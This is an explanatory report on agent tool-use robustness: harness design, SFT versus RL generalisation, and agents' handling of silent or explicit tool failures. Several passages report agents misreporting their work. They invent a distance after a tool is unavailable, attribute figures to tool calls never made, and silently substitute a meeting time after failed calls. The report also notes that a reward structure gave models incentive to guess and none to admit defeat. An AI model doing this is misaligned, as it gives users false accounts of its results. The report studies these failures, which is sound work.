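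Kim and colleagues also varied how much help the harness gave. The sparse harness describes each tool in one line, such as "Move to a receptacle." The middle one also lists the tools the agent can currently use after every step. The rich one adds what the agent is carrying and explains when each tool works, what it is for and how it relates to the others. Each model used the same harness in training and testing.

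Both training methods were forms of RL. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, while GiGPO also compares steps that different attempts took from the same situation. A model received 10 points for completing a task and lost 0.1 points for each invalid action. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the larger model completed.

| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed | Regrouped |
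|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Renaming the tools hurt this model's performance only a little, but regrouping them hurt it a lot. Training with GRPO and the sparse harness raised the score on the original tools from 7.4% to 55.6%, but lowered it on the regrouped tools from 13.5% to 2.7%, or from about 37 of 274 tasks to about 7.

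Before training, both models did better with the regrouped tools than with the original ones under all three harnesses, although the gains were small for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the regrouped tools weren't inherently harder to use. A generalization failure is therefore the most likely cause of the large losses after training.

However, only this one run out of twelve clearly fell below the untrained model. The smaller model's run with GRPO and the sparse harness scored 5.2% on the regrouped tools, about the same as the 5.4% before training, and the other ten runs scored higher than before training, often much higher. In most runs, the model learned something about the household that carried over to the new tools, even if it lost a good part of its score.

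On tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, the worst run also scored 0% with the original tools, whereas the untrained model scored 18.3%. It had therefore lost some ability before anyone changed the tools. Each score seems to come from three repeated tests of the same model, so a second round of training could have turned out differently.

### What the agents wrote instead

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at the larger model's calls to the regrouped tools after GiGPO training. With the sparse harness, 81.2% of the calls were invalid, meaning they named a nonexistent tool or had the wrong arguments. With the middle harness, 75.1% were invalid. With the rich harness, 95.7% were valid, but about a third of these still failed because the action was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a closed drawer.

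The share of invalid calls overstates the share of tasks that failed because of them. A stuck agent keeps making calls until it reaches the 50-step limit, while one that succeeds stops sooner. So an agent with 81.2% invalid calls could still complete a third of its tasks.

In the printed examples of invalid calls, the agents wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` or `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`, none of which exists in any version, rather than going back to the `Go` they had practiced. One wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, which takes the word for the action from the new schema but keeps the old call format, where the action is the tool's name. With the middle harness, three quarters of the calls were invalid even though it listed the usable tools after every step.

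Training can also make a model less responsive to information in general. Moving from the sparse to the rich harness raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score on the original tools from 7.4% to 29.0%. After GRPO training with the sparse harness, the same move barely changed its score, from 55.6% to 55.4%. The trained model may already have known much of what the longer descriptions explain. But it still had much to gain, since the model trained with the rich harness from the start reached 77.9%.

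After training the smaller model using GiGPO with the sparse harness, Kim and colleagues trained it for another 100 steps, a fifth of the original amount, with the rich harness. Its score rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still below the 82.1% it reached when trained with the rich harness throughout.

### Why some runs held up better

Agents that trained with the rich harness generally did better with the regrouped tools. The best of the larger model's runs scored 69.6%, down from 86.9%. The results don't show whether the detailed descriptions are responsible, because the rich harness differs from the sparse one in three ways and their effects weren't separated. With GRPO, the larger model scored higher on the regrouped tools with the middle harness (63.6%) than with the rich one (53.0%).

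A second experiment suggests that the descriptions are less essential. In WebShop, a simulated online store, Kim and colleagues trained the smaller model with a search tool and a general `Click` tool, then replaced `Click` with five specialized tools such as `ChooseOption`. They compared two harnesses with the same tool descriptions; the richer one only added a line showing which product options the agent had selected. After GiGPO training, switching to the new tools lowered the sparse-harness agent's score from 54.7% to 33.5%, but lowered the richer-harness agent's score only from 65.3% to 61.9%. The sparse-harness agent also needed about twice as many steps with the new tools.

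One possible reason a line about selected options helps an agent use renamed buttons is that, without it, the agent has to track its progress through its own past calls. It could then learn fixed sequences of calls that stop working when the tools change. An agent that can see the current state has less need of such sequences. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also report no untrained score for WebShop, so it isn't clear whether training there ever left a model worse off with the new tools.

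In ALFWorld, the simulator supplies the list of usable tools, but few real systems could give an agent an exact list of which actions will work next.

### From small models back to Claude

Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized models trained for a narrow job. Their agents trained on 13 tools in one simulated household, whereas a commercial model trains on far more varied material. Still, the study makes one part of Ronacher's hypothesis more plausible: training can make a model better with one interface and worse with another that offers the same functions. In both cases the agents also invented names that sound right but appear in no schema.

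The study doesn't support the other part, about forgiving harnesses. ALFWorld's harness rejected every malformed call and the training penalized each one, but the models still became tied to one schema. Rejecting bad calls taught the models to write valid calls for the original tools, but gave them no practice with different ones. If Anthropic made its training harness stricter, Claude might stop adding stray fields when it calls Claude Code's edit tool but still add them when it calls Pi's.

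The failures also differ greatly in severity. Opus 4.8 wrote the correct edit but added one extra field, in a session that was prone to this error, and strict checking could catch it every time. The worst ALFWorld agent, by contrast, could hardly act at all.

Neither problem would show up in a developer's usual tests, which run a model in the harness it trained with. For example, of two of the larger ALFWorld agents, the one trained with GiGPO and the sparse harness scores higher on the original tools (81.0%) than the one trained with GRPO and the middle harness (76.2%). With the regrouped tools, the first scores 33.2% and the second 63.6%.

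## Do imitation and reinforcement learning carry over to changed tools?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known answer to this question, but its title is about half right for changed tools. In the most direct test so far, an agent trained by RL coped much better than one trained by SFT when a tool had an unfamiliar name or when an error message pointed to a replacement. But the two agents lost about the same share of their successes when a tool returned nothing, and the RL agent lost a much larger share than the SFT agent when the user's request contained irrelevant text.

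### The original claim and two replies

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with one of the prompt's rules changed. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through a city, choosing compass directions in training and turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The navigation change resembles a restructured tool, because the model had to express the same moves in new terms.

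| Text-only task with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games won | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to navigate under the new rule, while RL improved it. RL's gain in the card game was small, though, and RL depended on some initial SFT. Both methods started from a model that already had some, because without it the model rambled and RL didn't help. RL also couldn't restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

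Two later studies attribute much of SFT's poor generalization to its usual training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with moves named up, down, left and right. The test prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Success under the new names rose briefly during training and then fell to near zero.

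Lin and colleagues then built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well on it as on the original puzzle. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the instructions for writing a move, which had been identical in every training example. When each training example instead used four random words for the moves and explained them, SFT models handled new names much better.

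Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the amount of data may explain the difference between RL and SFT. Their RL runs used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT typically uses one recorded solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. With one solution per problem, SFT did worse than RL. With as many solutions as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, SFT did about as well as RL, and it did better than RL when trained on a mixture of solutions from two models.

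Neither of these replies tested tools, and neither shows that RL is unnecessary. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from a model trained by RL, and Lin and colleagues used an RL-trained model to write the worked solutions that taught their SFT models to handle harder puzzles.

### Twelve tools for places in Beijing

In their OpenAgent study, Lv and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 simulated tools they built for looking up places in Beijing. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with arbitrary strings so that no model could answer from memory. For example, if a user asks for the location of the place with phone number 00001433, the agent must first look up the place's name, `sgtdfxvz`, and then that name's coordinates, because no tool finds a location by phone number. Tasks take one to six steps.

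They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks, one with SFT for 800 steps and the other with RL (GRPO) for 280 steps. The RL reward was 80% for a correct answer and 20% for correct formatting. On 880 new tasks with unaltered tools, the original model scored 29.3%, the SFT copy 82.3%, and the RL copy 91.4%.

The RL model's higher clean score makes it hard to compare directly with the SFT model. The table therefore also includes the RL model after 160 steps, when its clean score almost matched the final SFT model's.

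| Test | Untrained | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 160 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.3% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 91.4% |
| Random identifier as the tool's name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name, but the description forbids the use | 20.8% | 49.8% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8% | 55.2% | 53.0% | 62.5% |
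| New calculation rule in the description | 29.2% | 72.7% | 82.1% | 92.4% |
| Reversed dependencies between tools | 20.2% | 39.7% | 44.7% | 43.6% |
| New domain | 26.8% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 87.8% |
| Irrelevant text in the request | 14.0% | 75.2% | 55.7% | 61.0% |

Lv and colleagues sort their tests into four tiers: perceiving the request and the tools, interacting with tool outputs, reasoning about rules and order, and "internalization", which covers new domains and impossible tasks. Several tests alter one tool at a time, and the table gives their average over two or three tools. The scores cover all 880 tasks, including many that don't need the altered tool, so the losses on the affected tasks are larger than the table shows.

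Each score has a margin of error of about three points. The results also appear to come from a single training run per method, so another run might have produced different scores. As a partial check, Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both models. The trends were similar.

### New names and forbidden tools

Replacing a tool's name with a random identifier lowered the final RL model's score by 5 points and the SFT model's by 17. Even a change as small as renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the SFT model's score from 82.3% to 66.9%, while the RL model's score hardly changed.

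In a harder test, a tool's name conflicted with its description. The ticket tool `get_adult_cost_by_name` kept its name, but its new description limited it to service fees and forbade using it for ticket prices. Another tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, took over its original function. The SFT model called the forbidden tool 23.4% of the time, the RL model 4.8%, and the model before training 1.6%. SFT had therefore made the model more likely to go by the name, and RL had done so to a lesser degree.

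However, the RL model didn't always find the right tool. It rarely called the forbidden ticket tool, but its score still fell from 91.4% to 64.3%. It also made fewer calls per task than before, so it may sometimes have skipped the price lookup.

In one of the printed failures, the model read the distance tool's description and still misused the tool. The description now stated that the tool returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. The model repeated this, entered the coordinates of the two cities, and gave the result as the distance between two other places.

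### Two ways of mishandling feedback

The methods differed most when a tool stopped working and its error message named a second tool that could do the same job. The final RL model then lost only 2 points, while the SFT model lost 25. If the first tool instead returned nothing, the RL model lost 29 points and the SFT model lost 27.

The SFT model scored almost the same whatever the tool returned. With the distance tool, it scored 57.7% after an empty result, 58.8% after an error, 58.1% when the error named a replacement, and 58.2% when the message gave a new value for one of the arguments. About 28% of the tasks concern distances, so a drop of 24 points means the model failed almost every distance task it used to solve.

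Lv and colleagues conclude that the SFT model continues as if the feedback had confirmed its plan. They attribute this to the recorded sessions it imitated, which contained no failures. In one example, the distance tool returned an error stating that the `mode` argument now had to be 3. The SFT model restated the new value but invented a meaning for it, then looked up the name for a phone number. The RL model retried the call with the new value.

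The model could already respond to such messages before RL, and SFT removed most of that ability. Lv and colleagues score how quickly an agent stops calling a failed tool, with 1 for switching at once. When an error about the distance tool named a replacement, the untrained model and the RL model both scored 0.99, while the SFT model scored 0.12.

Even when a message explicitly gave a new argument value, the RL model's score with the distance tool fell to 68.5%, although the model adjusted its calls immediately. Its scores with two other tools didn't change.

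When a tool failed and no alternative existed, the right response was to decline. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases and the SFT model in only 0.2%. After a notice that the distance tool was unavailable, the SFT model claimed to have calculated a distance of 10,343.2 meters. In one case, the RL model acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then assumed a distance of 10,000 meters "for the sake of this exercise". In another, it correctly declined, but Lv and colleagues found that it, too, declined far too rarely.

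The reward helps explain why. Every training task had a solution, and a correctly formatted answer earned 0.2 even if it was wrong. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earned on average

$$0.2 + 0.8\,p$$

while a correctly formatted refusal earned 0.2. Guessing was never worse, and it was better whenever the guess had any chance of being right. RL thus gave the model a reason to take errors seriously, but none to admit defeat.

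The models behaved similarly when the request itself lacked information. One request read only "What is the adname for?", where "adname" means district name. The SFT model made no tool call and answered that the district was called "adname". The RL model searched for a place called "?", found no record, and answered that the district was unknown.

These examples illustrate the two patterns but are weaker evidence for them, since real sessions don't always fit. Lv and colleagues present one example as an SFT failure even though the SFT model follows the message to the replacement tool and gives the same answer as the RL model.

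### New rules, reversed steps and long requests

The RL model performed well when a tool's calculation rule changed. The ticket tools return a discounted price, and some tasks ask for the original one, so the agent has to divide by the discount factor. When the tool description changed the factor to 0.1, the RL model's score did not drop, while the SFT model's fell by about 10 points. In one failure, the SFT model wrote the new factor correctly but gave 18.8 / 0.1 as 94.0, which is the result of dividing by 0.2, the factor for children's tickets in training. It added the correct answer, 188, in brackets.

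Both models lost about half their successes when the order of the steps changed. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number to a name. Lv and colleagues reversed this loop, so that a name led to a phone number, for example, and explained the new order in the descriptions. The final RL model's score fell from 91.4% to 43.6%, and the SFT model's from 82.3% to 39.7%.

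RL's later gains were closely tied to the original order. Between steps 40 and 280, its clean score rose by 37 points, from 54.0% to 91.4%, but its score with the reversed tools rose by only 6 points. The SFT model scored between 13% and 17% with the reversed tools for the first 600 steps, below its score of 20.2% before training. It then jumped to 39.7% by step 800, although its scores on the other tests barely changed in that period. This jump could be a fluke, since there was only one run.

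When Lv and colleagues added a tool that did two steps at once, neither the SFT model nor the RL model lost much accuracy, because doing the steps separately still worked. But the SFT model used the new tool in only about 1% of its calls or less, compared with 4% to 15% for the RL model and 6% to 28% for the untrained model, depending on the tool.

The tools in the new domain, medicine, had new names, but the same chains of calls still solved the tasks. The RL model kept 96% of its clean score there, compared with 72% for the SFT model.

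The RL model handled reworded requests worse than the SFT model did. When Lv and colleagues buried a plain question in polite, rambling text, the final RL model lost 30 points and the SFT model lost 7. The gap was even wider when the two models were compared at equal scores on clean requests, with the SFT model scoring 75.2% on the rambling ones and the RL model 55.7%. The SFT model also did slightly better on vague or colloquial wording, scoring 78.3% against 74.8% for the final RL model. The reason isn't clear, since both models trained on the same requests. These tests didn't change the tools, but they show that RL doesn't make an agent robust in general.

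### Does longer training make agents more brittle?

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues, but their summary of the hardest tests seems to show the opposite for SFT. In the test with forbidden tools, the SFT model lost 67.7% of its clean score at step 200 and 50.4% at step 800. In the third tier, the loss fell from 39.9% to 28.0% over the same steps.

The detailed results explain part of the puzzle. The first pair of figures covers only the ticket tool, and the second pair, which Lv and colleagues describe as the test with reversed dependencies, matches the results for the new domain. Averaged over all three tools, the test with forbidden tools went as follows:

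| Training | Clean score | Familiar name, forbidden use | Drop in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 20.8% | 8.5 | 29% |
| SFT, step 200 | 65.6% | 34.7% | 30.9 | 47% |
| SFT, step 400 | 80.8% | 47.1% | 33.7 | 42% |
| SFT, step 800 | 82.3% | 49.8% | 32.5 | 39% |
| RL, step 40 | 54.0% | 48.2% | 5.8 | 11% |
| RL, step 160 | 81.8% | 66.0% | 15.8 | 19% |
| RL, step 280 | 91.4% | 68.7% | 22.7 | 25% |

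SFT made the agent more brittle in the first 200 steps, but after that the share of its score lost when the tools were altered shrank. RL fits the claim of steady decline better, since that share more than doubled between steps 40 and 280. But the RL agent's score with the altered tools also rose, from 48.2% to 68.7%, so the longer-trained agent completed more tasks despite being more brittle.

The average also hides differences between the tools. With the distance tool alone, the share that the SFT model lost rose from 22% at step 200 to 37% at step 800, so the claim holds for that tool.

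Some of the apparent decline comes from the choice of measure. When a tool returned nothing, the SFT model's score dropped by 22 points at step 200 and 27 at step 800, but its clean score had also risen, so the loss was 33% of that score at both steps. Lv and colleagues also divide the rate of invalid calls by the rate with the original tools. For a distance tool with a random name, this ratio rose from 4 to 74 between the same steps, while the rate of invalid calls fell from 13.8% to 9.5%. The ratio rose only because invalid calls almost disappeared with the original tools.

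### Moving agents to another environment

A changed tool is a fairly small shift compared with a new environment, where the task, tools and outputs all differ. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models by RL in one of five environments and tested them in all five: the WebShop store, the ALFWorld household, a quiz with a search engine, a crafting game and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others.

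Skills carried over best between similar tasks. After training on the quiz, the model's WebShop score rose from 28.6% to 47.1%. It had learned to search for key details, whereas the untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the search bar. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to about 10%.

Xi and colleagues suggest that training on BabyAI made the model dependent on help, because BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation, since the 3-billion-parameter model had the same training with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%.

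A small student project at Stanford tested the explanation by training the smaller model in BabyAI with and without the list. The list made no difference to the model's results in ALFWorld. This is weak evidence, because the project ran each condition only once and the untrained model solved just 1% of the ALFWorld tasks, so training could hardly have lowered its score. The project also didn't test WebShop, where the puzzling drop had occurred.

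In the Meta-led study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found more harm than Xi and colleagues did. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by RL in one of four environments, and its success rate in the others mostly fell. For example, training in WebShop lowered its success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%, and training in Sokoban lowered its success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. But the model had only just learned to use WebShop, in a short earlier round of RL, so the second drop may partly reflect how new and shallow that skill was.

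SFT could protect such skills. Liu and colleagues used SFT to train another copy of the model on sessions from three of the environments before RL. After RL on Sokoban, this copy lost 11% of its WebShop successes, compared with 56% without SFT. The model had generated the WebShop and ALFWorld sessions itself, and Liu and colleagues hadn't removed the failures, so even imperfect examples helped.

The protection didn't extend to Sokoban, which wasn't in the SFT examples. After RL in WebShop, the copy with SFT lost 36% of its Sokoban successes, while the copy without SFT lost none. Liu and colleagues also found that models kept more of their skills in other environments if they reasoned step by step during RL.

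Xi and colleagues found less forgetting when they trained a model in two environments, one after the other. After training in WebShop and then in the crafting game, the larger model scored 82.5% in the crafting game and 86.3% in WebShop, almost the same as its WebShop score before the crafting-game training.

### How far RL's advantage goes

How well RL carries over seems to depend on how much of the procedure stays the same. Lv and colleagues' RL model handled new names and a new domain where the old chains of calls still worked, but it lost half its successes when the chains ran backward. The ALFWorld experiments in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* fit this pattern. After RL, Kim and colleagues' larger model lost little when its tools were renamed but much more when they were regrouped. When the whole task changes, as in Xi and colleagues' study, most of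 the gain from RL disappears.

RL's lead over SFT is harder to interpret, because Lv and colleagues trained their SFT model under both conditions that the replies to Chu and colleagues criticize. Every training example had the same tool definitions, and there was apparently only one recorded session per task, where RL had eight attempts. The constant definitions can't fully explain the gap, because the RL model trained with them too and still handled new names better. The number of sessions might matter more, but nobody has yet repeated Hou and colleagues' comparison with tools. SFT can do better than it did here. Lv and colleagues' own remedy, adding disturbed sessions to the SFT data, removed most of its losses on the hardest tests.

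Another possible explanation is that the model forgets less during RL than during SFT. Before training, it already switched tools when a message told it to, rarely called the forbidden tool, and used shortcuts. RL preserved much of this behavior, while SFT removed most of it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did. If less forgetting is the main reason for RL's advantage, an RL-trained agent's robustness should depend heavily on the model it started from. Lv and colleagues used only one starting model, so they couldn't test this prediction.

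## Why do agents recover badly when a tool fails or misleads them?

Agents recover badly when a tool fails without reporting an error, mainly because they accept its wrong output without checking it. They do better when the tool returns a clear error, but even then, many keep calling tools that worked earlier or finish the task without the missing result. Researchers have tested several possible causes, but only in a few models.

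### Explicit and silent failures

A failure is explicit if the tool returns an error, such as a timeout message or an error code, and silent if the output looks normal but is empty, outdated or wrong. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines this distinction with one between temporary faults, which disappear when the agent calls the tool again, and permanent ones.

In one of their sample requests, a user who wants to invest in Apple asks for the current share price in euros. The agent has to call a price tool and then convert the result. The price tool could fail in four ways:

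| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The tool returns "Service Temporarily Unavailable". The agent should call it again. | The tool returns "Tool Permanently Removed". The agent should switch to another price tool or, if there is none, stop and explain why. |
| Silent | The tool returns a price of −$50 once. The agent should notice that a share price can't be negative and call again. | The tool returns −$50 every time. The agent should use another source or, if there is none, stop and explain why. |

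The silent failures are more dangerous because nothing prevents the agent from converting −$50 into euros and reporting the result.

Sometimes the agent should ask the user what to do, for example if the license for the price tool has expired and a new one costs money. Retrying isn't always safe. If a tool for buying shares times out, the order may have gone through, so the agent should check for the order before trying again.

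An explicit failure can become silent before it reaches the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a bug saved an error page as ordinary content. A language model read the page and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models). The assistant then sent the analysis to the user as a routine report.

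People reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, while most automated checks detected nothing wrong. Wu included only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a while, so the study doesn't show how common silent failures are.

### Finding another way in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task has one clean version and one for each of the four kinds of failure, for a total of 2,000 versions. In a quarter of the tasks, only one sequence of calls works, so the agent should stop if a tool on that path fails permanently. In the other tasks, it can replace the faulty tool with another. If several tools could do the same step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so no agent can avoid it by luck.

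A language model wrote the silent faults and was told to make them obvious without outside information. For example, a tool might return Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's, or confirm a booking without giving a booking number.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention failures. The other prompt warns that tools may fail, advises the agent to consider whether each output makes sense, and instructs it to stop if no available tool can do a required step. The table shows success rates for seven of the models, with the rate under the standard prompt before each arrow and the rate under the warning prompt after it.

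| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |
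| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5 → 44.3% | 22.8 → 25.3% | 9.5 → 9.3% | 7.3 → 9.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 42.5 → 48.5% | 15.5 → 27.8% | 4.8 → 11.3% | 4.8 → 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3 → 48.8% | 18.8 → 24.0% | 3.3 → 9.5% | 2.3 → 6.0% |

Temporary faults allow the clearest comparison between explicit and silent faults, because the agent can fix either kind by repeating one call. With the standard prompt, these models succeeded on 37% to 68% of the tasks when the fault was explicit, but on at most 12% when it was silent. Most of that difference must come from the models failing to notice the silent fault.

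The low scores are partly due to the standard prompt, which requires the agent to complete everything even though the benchmark sometimes counts stopping as correct. When an explicit, permanent fault blocked the only path, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded correctly in 9% of tasks with the standard prompt and in 60% with the warning. Some apparent failures to recover therefore occur because the agent follows an unsuitable instruction.

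Permission to stop doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. On the simplest tasks with a replaceable tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success after a temporary silent fault rose from 9% to 51%, even though none of these tasks required stopping. Claude could evidently detect many of the errors but usually didn't check for them without a reminder.

Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from about 60% of explicit faults and only 23% of silent ones. A successful retry, a switch to another tool or a justified stop counts as recovery, even if the agent later failed the task for another reason. The models recovered from 81% of temporary explicit faults but only 38% of permanent ones, so a clear error message often isn't enough when the agent has to find another approach.

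Agents don't always recover from a silent fault, even when they notice it. In one published example, the agent recognized that the data were corrupted but still called the next tool.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of 17.9 points on clean tasks and only 4.9 points in recovery. But these models come from four developers, and the two Qwen3.5 models have almost the same clean score although one is eleven times larger. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

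Newer models handle explicit faults much better, as AgentFaultBench showed, but Dip and colleagues' results suggest that silent ones are still hard for them.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

An agent can also mishandle a tool that works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price. The model should use the returned value. In the other 250, the model should answer directly without using the available tools.

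Soni distinguishes four failures. The model can skip a necessary call, make the call but ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool it doesn't need. A set of fixed rules and two language models each labeled every answer, and the majority label was used. The first four columns of figures cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers those that don't.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Invented details | Needless call |
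|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 84.1% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
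| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.1% | 19.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.4% | 21.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 27B | 73.5% | 24.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 71.5% | 24.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
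| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The top three models' margins of error overlap. On tasks that need a tool, every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed most often by skipping the call. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow written procedures, found a similar pattern, with skipped required calls making up 58% of failures. Agents often changed a record without first looking up what the procedure told them to check.

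A skipped call can be hard for a user to spot. Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls, yet some of their answers attributed plausible figures to a tool. A fault in the software that reads the calls may explain why one of them, Mistral 7B, had no valid calls.

The Llama models called tools on most of the tasks that didn't need them, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama, never did. Size therefore can't explain the unnecessary calls, which Soni attributes to differences between model families and their training.

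In ToolFailBench, every model except the Llama models ignored the tool's result in less than 6% of the tasks that needed a tool. This is consistent with the poor results in ToolMaze, because a model that accepts every tool output will do well on ToolFailBench, where the surprising values are correct, and badly on ToolMaze's silent faults. Training agents to be more suspicious of tools in general could therefore make them worse at using tools that work.

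How much an agent should doubt an output *y* depends on how often tools fail and on how likely a working tool is to return *y*:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid y)}{P(\text{no fault}\mid y)}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\cdot\frac{P(y\mid\text{fault})}{P(y\mid\text{no fault})}$$

Suppose one output in a thousand is faulty, and a faulty tool is five times as likely as a working one to return a particular unexpected share price. The odds are still about 200 to 1 that the tool is working, so the agent should use the price. But a working tool almost never returns a negative price. A faulty tool is so much more likely to return one that the agent should suspect a fault even if faults are rare.

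### Fixed routines

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examines how agents respond when the tools they have been using stop working. It adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent schedules meetings over 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools, all with the same function but different names, and only one group works at a time. Calls to the other groups return only a failure mark, so the failures are explicit, but no message announces that the working group has changed.

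The working group changes after turn 15. After turn 40, it either stays the same, returns to the first group, or switches to the third, which has never worked before. The table shows the share of the next 25 turns that four models completed, averaged over 16 runs. The last column shows how often an agent used the same combination of groups on every turn after a possible change.

| Model | Same group | Return to first group | New group | Fixed routine |
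|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 66% |

All four models did worst when a new group started working. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of the turns in that situation, but in only six runs.

DeepSeek often chose one group of tools early and kept using it. In one printed run, it kept calling the first group long after those tools had stopped working. The user wanted a meeting on Tuesday morning, but when the calls failed, the model wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, took an afternoon time from a time-zone comparison tool, and moved on to drafting the invitation. It did much the same for the next 25 turns.

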